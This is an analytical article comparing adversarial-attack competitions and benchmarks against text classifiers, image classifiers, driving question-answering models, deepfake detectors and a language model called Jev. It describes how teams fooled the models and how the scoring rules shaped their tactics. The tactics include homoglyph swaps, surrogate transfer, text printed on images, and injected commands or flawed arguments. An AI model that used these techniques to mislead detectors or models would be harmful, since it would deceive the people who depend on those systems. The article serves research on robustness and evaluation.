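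Przybyła and colleagues looked through OpenFact's texts and found changes to key details such as times and places. They blame TextTrojaners' low rating on choosing replacement words only to fit the context, and on deleting words, which can make a sentence meaningless.

BLEURT scored texts with homoglyphs too low and texts with changed facts too high. MMU_NLP's texts had a lower semantic score than TextTrojaners' (0.78 against 0.84), although people said that 96% of MMU_NLP's texts kept their meaning and only 7% of TextTrojaners' did. BLEURT is a language model, so look-alike letters probably disrupt it much as they disrupt the victim model. A stricter BLEURT threshold would not have solved the problem, because it would have rejected many of MMU_NLP's valid texts before TextTrojaners' invalid ones.

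Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues (2024) describe the same contrast outside the contest in *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models*. They note that attacks on whole tokens tend to change the meaning, whereas attacks on characters easily preserve it. Researchers have paid less attention to character attacks, partly because of a belief, which the paper disputes, that they are easy to defend against.

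### Combining success with the human ratings

The human ranking has the opposite weakness to the leaderboard, since it does not measure how often an attack fools the victim. An attack that succeeded on only one text in a hundred, but preserved its meaning, would score 100%. Multiplying each team's success rate by its human rating estimates how often its attack changed the victim's decision and kept the meaning. The organisers did not publish this calculation.

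| Team | Success rate | Rated as preserving the meaning | Product | Mean queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMU_NLP | 0.68 | 0.96 | 0.65 | 201 |
| TurQUaz | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 91 |
| SINAI | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 43 |
| Palöri | 1.00 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 118 |
| OpenFact | 1.00 | 0.11 | 0.11 | Not reported |
| TextTrojaners | 1.00 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 499 |

MMU_NLP's lead over TurQUaz is too small to mean much, because with 100 rated texts, TurQUaz's 62% has a margin of error of nearly ten percentage points. TurQUaz also needed fewer than half as many queries. The gap between the top three and the bottom three is far too large to be due to chance.

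SINAI's place is uncertain for a different reason. Valle-Aguilera and colleagues report a success rate of 92% in this setting, but the official results give 50%, and neither paper explains the difference. At 92%, SINAI's product would be 0.91, and SINAI would easily lead this ranking. On the official leaderboard, SINAI's average would rise only from 0.351 to about 0.373, and it would still be in last place.

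### How far the ratings can be trusted

Fact checking is probably one of the tasks on which word substitution does worst, because changing a single word, such as a date, can change the claim being checked, while a propaganda sentence can lose an adjective and remain propaganda. When Przybyła and colleagues earlier checked BERT-ATTACK examples by hand, they also found more changes of meaning in fact checking than in propaganda, and more still in rumours. Raters might therefore have scored OpenFact and TextTrojaners much higher on some of the other four tasks, which supplied most of the two teams' leaderboard scores. The choice of victim model probably matters less, since BERT-ATTACK succeeded on fact checking about as often against the surprise model (79%) as against ordinary BERT (77%).

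The raters also judged changes of meaning strictly. The texts contain a claim and evidence, and a changed year in an irrelevant part of the evidence counts as a change of meaning even if the correct verdict stays the same. Some of the texts they rejected may still have led the classifier to a wrong answer.

They did not always agree. The organisers report a Cohen's kappa of 0.52, which measures agreement beyond chance:

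κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of pairs on which two raters agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. If both raters used the three labels about as often as they appear in the final results, pₑ is 0.38, and a kappa of 0.52 corresponds to agreement on about 70% of pairs. Valle-Aguilera and colleagues give a kappa of 0.59, which would correspond to about 75%. The organisers asked participants to rate 100 pairs in roughly an hour, or about 36 seconds per pair.

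Half of the raters had also competed. Valle-Aguilera and colleagues describe the rating as anonymous, but someone who has built a homoglyph attack can easily recognise one. This seems unlikely to have produced a gap as wide as 99% to 7%, though it could have affected closer results.

A larger gap in the evidence is that the ratings do not show whether an ordinary reader would notice an odd letter or a split word, or distrust the post because of it. The raters saw every difference highlighted and answered a question about meaning, although Przybyła and colleagues write that homoglyphs can deceive the rater's eye. The organisers acknowledge that readers may refuse to engage with a message that looks distorted, and that the evaluation did not measure this. SINAI's 99% is therefore good evidence that its texts kept their meaning, but not that they looked authentic.

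### Testing better measures on the ratings

The organisers wanted the ratings to help researchers develop better similarity measures, and released them for anyone to use. CheckThat! Lab's *CLEF2024 InCrediblAE Manual Evaluation Dataset* (2024) contains the original and altered texts, each rater's label and confidence, and the final label. Its description lists 318 texts that preserve the meaning, 246 that change it and 116 that make no sense. The total is 680, but the contest paper gives 600, and the description does not explain the difference.

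A researcher could test a new measure on these pairs by checking whether it separates the 318 from the rest. A good result would need careful interpretation, because the ratings depend so strongly on the type of attack. A rule that accepted every text from SINAI, MMU_NLP and TurQUaz and rejected every text from the other teams would match the published ratings in about 525 of 600 cases, or 88%. A program could come close to that figure by checking only whether any whole word had been replaced, without measuring meaning.

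Telling good texts from bad ones is a harder test when the same method made both. The ratings include few good examples of word substitution, since only about 32 of the 300 texts from OpenFact, TextTrojaners and Palöri kept their meaning. TurQUaz's texts are split more evenly between good and bad, but many of the bad ones are unreadable rather than false, so recognizing them takes a different skill from spotting a changed year.

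## How other contests set limits and what attackers did

InCrediblAE had no query limit and measured similarity with software, and teams built attacks to suit both rules. Other contests have differed in the feedback an attacker gets, the number of tries, how similarity is measured and the penalty for failure.

The Adversarial Vision Challenge (2018) pitted attacks on image classifiers against classifiers built to resist them. A 2021 contest run by Alibaba and Tsinghua University had entrants alter ImageNet photographs and set no limit on pixel changes. A 2026 contest at AdvML, a workshop of the computer-vision conference CVPR, targeted models that answer questions about traffic scenes. Two contests at the ACM Multimedia conference, in 2025 and 2026, targeted detectors of deepfakes (realistic AI-generated images). JevAdvBench is a benchmark, so its researchers ran the attacks themselves. The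 models they attacked return a decision, such as the probability that a statement is true, instead of text.

| Contest or benchmark | Feedback | Tries | Similarity measure | Effect of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial Vision Challenge, 2018 | Label for each query | 1,000 queries per image, five submissions a day | L2 distance | Counts as the distance to a grey image |
| Unrestricted ImageNet contest, 2021 | One score per submission | Five submissions a day | FID and LPIPS, then human ratings | No points for the image |
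| AdvML driving challenge, 2026 | One score per submission | Two submissions a day | Image similarity and length of added text | Fewer points the more correct the answer |
| Deepfake-detector challenge, 2026 | None from the hidden detectors | One scored submission | SSIM and LPIPS | Lowers the accuracy part of the score |
| JevAdvBench, 2026 | Probabilities for each query | 64 to 1,024 queries per question, depending on the method | Correct answer must stay the same | Lowers the success rate |

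### What a failure costs

Entrants in the Adversarial Vision Challenge submitted programs instead of altered images. A program could query the victim 1,000 times for each 64 × 64 photograph and saw only the labels it returned. In their contest proposal, *Adversarial Vision Challenge*, Brendel, Rauber and colleagues (2018) argue that real systems such as self-driving cars do not reveal confidence values, and that defenders can easily make scores and gradients useless to an attacker. They allowed queries because a contest the year before had allowed none, which made defence much simpler.

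A query limit also saves the organisers money. Brendel, Rauber and colleagues (2020) calculate in a later report, also called *Adversarial Vision Challenge*, that testing 100 attacks on 100 classifiers, with 200 images and 1,000 queries per image, would take 2 billion queries and up to 925 days on one graphics processor. Knockout rounds reduced the time to at most 82 days. The proposal allowed one submission a day, but the actual contest allowed five.

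An attack's score was the median L2 distance between its altered images and the originals, measured on the five strongest classifiers, and lower was better. If the attack failed on an image, the distance from the original to a uniform grey image counted instead, according to AIcrowd's contest page, *NIPS 2018 : Adversarial Vision Challenge (Untargeted Attack Track)*. An attack therefore gained nothing from a small change that did not fool the classifier. It did better to find any misclassified image first, even one far from the original, and then use its remaining queries to bring that image closer.

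The median makes this incentive uneven, as an invented example of three attacks on five images shows. Each failure counts as a distance of 28, which is roughly the distance between a photograph of this size with ordinary contrast and a plain grey image, with colour values from 0 to 1.

| Attack | Distances | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, fails on three images | 1, 1, 28, 28, 28 | 28 | 17.2 |
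| B, always succeeds | 5, 5, 6, 8, 9 | 6 | 6.6 |
| C, fails on two images | 1, 1, 2, 28, 28 | 2 | 12.0 |

Attack A fails on more than half of the images, so its score, the median distance, is just the penalty for failure. Attack C fails on 40% of the images but still beats B, which never fails. Once an attack succeeds on most images, turning another failure into a success improves the score only if the new distance is small enough to lower the median.

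The winning teams first found an image that fooled the victim model, then refined it. JeromeR, first in the untargeted track, ran two gradient attacks on each of 11 surrogates, which gave 22 directions for changing the image. For each direction, the program took larger and larger steps until the victim's label changed, then used binary search to find the boundary. It kept the boundary image closest to the original and refined it with the Boundary Attack. The team found that adversarially trained surrogates gave better directions.

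The team csy530216, second in the same track, also started from an image that transferred from a surrogate. Its random search varied the 300 values of a 10 × 10 colour pattern, enlarged to cover the middle of the photograph, rather than all 12,288 colour values. Brunner and Diehl came second in the targeted track with their surrogate-guided Boundary Attack. Petuum-CMU won that track using its queries very differently. The team says it made three altered images on its own models, tested each on the victim and kept the working one closest to the original.

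None of these teams cites the grey-image rule as its reason, so the link between the rule and the tactic is an inference. Label-only feedback alone would explain much of the tactic, since most label-only attacks start from a wrong label. When JeromeR's targeted attack found no adversarial example, it returned a training image of the target class, which suggests some concern about failures. The fallback probably did not help the score, because two unrelated photographs usually differ from each other more than either differs from plain grey.

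The three best untargeted attacks had median distances of 1.600, 1.639 and 2.124. With colour values scaled from 0 to 1, a distance of 1.6 is equivalent to changing every value by about 1.4% of the range. Brendel and colleagues report that with 1,000 queries, the winning attacks came much closer to the performance of attacks with full access than the organisers' baselines did. But the rules required classifiers to treat each image separately and always give the same answer to the same input, which excluded stateful detection and fresh random noise. The results therefore do not show what 1,000 queries would achieve against a service that monitors its users' queries.

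### Quality judged by software, then by people

The 2021 contest had three stages, each with 5,000 new photographs. Entrants could not query the victims. They altered the images on their own machines and handed them in, up to five times a day according to Tianchi's *CVPR-2021 AIC-VI*, the contest page. Chen, Mao and colleagues (2021), in *Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition*, give the score for the first two stages:

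machine score = 100 × success rate × √(1 − min(FID, 200) / 200) × √(1 − 2(LPIPS − 0.2)).

An attacker could change an image up to an LPIPS of 0.2 without losing points. An LPIPS of 0.3 lowered the score by about 11%, and 0.7 or more reduced it to zero. The organisers included LPIPS to stop people from submitting unrelated public images that already fooled classifiers.

This safeguard against cheating also discouraged the large edits that the contest was meant to encourage. For example, Advers, which finished fourth, reported trying many methods in the first stage and choosing ordinary ℓ∞ noise, with a limit of 32/255 for each colour value, because it had a higher machine score. The winning team, AdvRandom, and the fifth-placed team, fangzheng00, also used ℓ∞ limits, although the rules required none.

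For the final ranking, teams submitted their programs, and the organisers ran them on the last 5,000 photographs. Five people compared each successful image with its original. If most of them thought the meaning had changed, the image received no points. Otherwise it received up to one point, depending on its average quality rating out of five.

The published figures make it possible to roughly separate success from quality in the final stage. In the average rating below, an image whose meaning changed counts as zero. Some entries are calculated from the final scores and the teams' own reports.

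| Team | Machine score, second stage | Success rate, final stage | Average rating out of 5 | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvRandom | 74.93 | About 78% | 2.85 | 2,210 |
| GoodAdv | 57.32 | About 92% or more | 2.3 or less | 2,114 |
| DemiguiseWoo | 63.31 | Not given | Not given | 1,861 |
| Advers | 66.27 | 95.5% | 1.90 | 1,816 |
| fangzheng00 | 56.37 | 78.4% | 2.30 | 1,805 |

AdvRandom won despite a much lower success rate than Advers because its images looked better. Human judgement moved Advers from second to fourth among these five teams and GoodAdv from fourth to second. AdvRandom stayed first, whereas in InCrediblAE human judgement changed the leader. Chen and colleagues attribute GoodAdv's second place to good visual quality, but the calculated figures suggest that its high success rate in the final stage mattered more.

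AdvRandom's report ties its tactic directly to the scoring. Because the final score depended on both success and quality, the team looked for the smallest change that would fool an unknown victim. It worked as follows:

1. Divide the available surrogates into two groups of eight.
2. Make an altered image on one group with a limit of 4/255.
3. Test it on the other group. If the probability of the correct class is below 1%, keep the image.
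4. Otherwise repeat with limits of 6, 8, 12, 16, 32 and finally 64.

The second group replaces queries to the victim, and each photograph gets its own limit. GoodAdv instead put most of its changes into high frequencies, the fine detail that human eyes are less sensitive to. It also used the same pattern of frequency changes for all three colours to avoid visible colour shifts.

The choice of victim classifiers may have helped noise win as much as the formula did. The organisers used standard classifiers in the first two stages and protected them only by padding and blurring the input. In later tests reported in *Towards Transferable Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Minimum Changes* (Liu, Zhang and Zhang, 2022), AdvRandom's kind of noise reduced the accuracy of one adversarially trained classifier only from 80.3% to 78.7%, while a version that altered colours and textures reduced it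 to 47.8%. A contest with adversarially trained victims might have rewarded larger, more natural-looking edits.

The size of the contest is unclear. Liu and colleagues, who competed as AdvRandom, count 1,559 teams, while the organisers report 3,007 submissions from around 100 teams. The higher team count may include teams that registered but never submitted.

### A price on every added character

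Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Technical Report on the CVPR 2026@AdvML Workshop Challenge*, describe a contest in which attackers could alter both pictures and text. Each of the 200 scenes in a phase had photographs from six cameras on a car and a list of questions, such as whether a collision was likely. Attackers could change the photographs and add text after a question, but changing the question itself scored zero. The score for a scene with N questions was

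scene score = (1/N) × Σ (100 − Gⱼ) × S × 0.99^xⱼ.

Here Gⱼ is a language model's rating of how correct the answer to question j is, from 0 to 100. S is the average similarity between the original and altered photographs, computed from image embeddings, and xⱼ is the number of characters added to the question. The final score was the average across all scenes.

Each added character reduces the remaining score by 1%, so adding 69 characters halves it. The table applies the formula to three hypothetical attacks on one question.

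| Attack | Correctness of the answer | Image similarity | Added characters | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 20 | 0.93 | 0 | 74.4 |
| Photographs and short text | 10 | 0.93 | 5 | 79.6 |
| Photographs and longer text | 10 | 0.93 | 20 | 68.5 |

Both additions make the answer worse by the same amount, but only the short one is worth its cost.

The organisers conclude that this penalty favoured attacks on the photographs, and the teams' reports support this conclusion. The winning team, MR-CAS, left all the questions unchanged, which it says avoided the length penalty. Three of the other four teams whose methods the organisers examined also relied mainly or entirely on the photographs.

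The exception was team_tong, in second place, which added at most six characters to any question, such as "No." or "None." In the team's tests, using its local version of the score, the best combination of image changes and short additions scored 86.58, compared with 85.70 without any added text. Without the length penalty, which multiplied the score by 0.9608 on average, the first figure would be about 90.1. The added text therefore raised the score by about 4.4 points before the penalty and only 0.9 after it.

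But added text alone was a weak attack in at least one test. With text added to the questions, team_hymeng scored 37.84, compared with 36.71 for unaltered inputs. The team suggests that the model may have ignored the additions as unnatural noise.

Several leading teams moved text into the photographs, where it lowered the score less than it would have in the question. MR-CAS blurred the areas that seemed to matter for the answer and printed three lines of meaningless yellow characters on every camera view. The team used a genetic search to choose the characters. Image similarity fell to 0.925, compared with 0.998 for the blur alone. If each line had nine characters, as the team's settings suggest, adding the same 27 characters to a question would have multiplied that question's score by 0.76.

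In MR-CAS's local tests, random characters worked better than meaningful words (38.6 versus 32.9), and optimised characters scored 42.2. team_hymeng instead put six short, readable phrases about objects and dangers on each photograph. The boxes around them covered 7.7% of the average photograph. The team acknowledges that the text is visible and may not resemble a stealthy attack. The scoring rule kept most image embeddings close to the originals but did not require the photographs to look authentic.

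### Checking the answer after the search

A similarity rule can also be applied only after an attack has finished. *JevAdvBench* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve attack methods on Jev, a model that answers questions about a text with a probability, a choice or a level on a scale. The searches used Jev's probabilities to improve each altered input, but they could not check as they ran whether the correct answer had stayed the same. The researchers told the language model that wrote the changes to preserve the answer, and they ran other checks at the end.

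Language models did most of the checking. They first voted on whether the original answer was still correct after the change. Every altered input that fooled any tested model then went through a stricter check, in which a language model from another company had to confirm each removal. The review kept 5,586 of 7,802 altered inputs. An attack counted as a success only if Jev had answered the original question correctly.

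The table shows seven of the twelve methods. "Near-miss options" are wrong choices that differ from the correct one in a single detail.

| Method | Query budget per question | Kept by the review | Success rate on Jev |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character edits | 1,024 | 73% | 24.1% |
| Synonyms | 256 | 69% | 9.1% |
| Rephrased sentence | 64 | 93% | 8.0% |
| Irrelevant background | 96 | 43% | 67.4% |
| Flawed argument | 96 | 69% | 77.2% |
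| Command to give a wrong answer | 96 | 69% | 92.0% |
| Near-miss options | 64 | 19% | 8.3% |

Without the review, the near-miss method would have appeared to succeed 38.4% of the time instead of 8.3%. Most of the difference came from added options that restated the correct answer, so choosing one was not a mistake. This shows that a search without a validity check can produce false successes. The low rate does not show that near-miss options are a poor method, because each search stopped at its first apparent success. If the attacker had checked validity during the search, it could have continued past false successes and might have found a valid one.

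The rule also sets no limit on how much text an attacker may add. One question asked how many disposable virtual cards a customer can make in a day, and the correct choice was "limit". Small edits to the wording left Jev's choice unchanged, but adding an argument that the answer must be the account balance changed it to "balance", with a confidence of at least 0.96. Under the driving challenge's text penalty, a 200-character argument would have kept only 13% of its score.

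The separate budgets make it harder to compare the methods. Successful character edits took a median of 578 queries, while successful arguments and commands took about 24. No contextual method was allowed as many as 578 queries. Character edits accounted for more than 60% of the roughly one million search queries. An equal budget would probably have widened the gap between character edits and added arguments.

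Repeated queries still mattered for most methods. In a sample of 465 question-method combinations, the first proposal succeeded in 13.1% of cases and the full search in 43.2%. The search succeeded within 24 queries in 29.0% of cases.

### What attackers could learn from submissions

A submission can work like a slow, imprecise query, because its score helps the team choose the next version. The driving challenge allowed two submissions a day, or about 40 in the second phase, and returned only a total score. Three of the five leading teams report official scores for successive versions or variants. Over five versions, team_tong's score rose from 45.90 to 75.93. WZBC_AbeLiuXL tested seven configurations, and its score rose from 50.23 to 71.19. team_hymeng reports 11 results. Teams may have made some of these submissions for the technical report, in which the organisers required such comparisons.

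Teams could also use official scores to identify changes that worked only on their own model. One setting raised team_tong's local score from 65.72 to 84.23 but lowered its official score from 71.25 to 62.37. Because the team could submit more than once, it saw the drop and returned to more moderate settings.

This difference between local and official scores mattered because the second phase added a hidden model. In the first phase, the teams knew that the only victim model was DriveLM-Agent, and some reproduced it on their own machines. The second phase used 200 new scenes and averaged the scores on DriveLM-Agent and Dolphins, another model for driving questions, whose identity the organisers kept secret.

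| Top 20 entries | Lowest score | Highest score | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| First phase | 38.38 | 56.81 | 18.43 |
| Second phase | 36.63 | 76.63 | 40.00 |

Zhang and colleagues say the wider range of scores is consistent with a hidden model being harder to fool, but caution that the scores alone cannot show what caused it. A harder test does not explain why the best scores rose by almost 20 points. Teams had more time to improve their methods, the scenes were new, and the hidden model may have been easier to mislead or less accurate from the start.

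Unaltered inputs scored 36.71. Six of the top 20 entries in the second phase finished within two points of that score, and the twentieth finished slightly below it. The attacks therefore ranged from almost no effect to a gain of about 40 points. In the rankings, MR-CAS rose from fifth to first and team_tong from eighteenth to second, while team_hymeng fell from first to fifth after the organisers disqualified two teams for missing reports.

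The 2026 deepfake contest removed this feedback entirely. Entrants received 1,600 generated images to alter so that detectors would label them as real, according to IPLab's contest page, *2nd Adversarial Attacks on Deepfake Detectors*. The organisers trained eight detectors and released two. One of the released detectors and some of the hidden ones worked with the frequencies in an image. The organisers scored only one altered set per team, and a later submission replaced an earlier one. Before scoring, they applied random compression and the kind of processing that social media platforms use.

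Under these rules, an attacker has little choice but to rely on transfer attacks. The attacker can use the two released detectors as surrogates, perhaps making the changes with one and testing them on the other, as AdvRandom did with its two groups. The changes must also survive compression, which favours coarser patterns over fine noise. Both points are inferences from the rules, since the page gives scores but does not describe the methods.

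FakeBusters@UNISA won with 5,561.78 points, ahead of CASALab MSU with 4,725.74. Both teams came from the University of Salerno. The third team scored 2,845.52. The final score combined SSIM, LPIPS and the share of images that fooled the detectors, so these totals do not show whether the leaders' attacks transferred better or altered the images less. IPLab refers to scoring by six detectors in one place and by all detectors in another, so it is unclear whether the two released detectors counted toward the score.

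MR-CAS won the previous year's contest, IPLab's *1st Adversarial Attacks on Deepfake Detectors*, according to its programme. A team with the same name and university won the 2026 driving challenge. Safe AI came second in 2025 but eighth in 2026, when the organisers added compression and social-media processing. The entrants had also changed, so Safe AI's drop is weak evidence about the effect of the new rules.

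All four teams that described their attacks in the Adversarial Vision Challenge used surrogates, even though the rules allowed them to test each image with up to 1,000 queries. If an image failed to transfer, JeromeR could use queries to find the victim's boundary and correct the image, whereas an entrant in the deepfake contest had to submit the image without knowing whether it worked.
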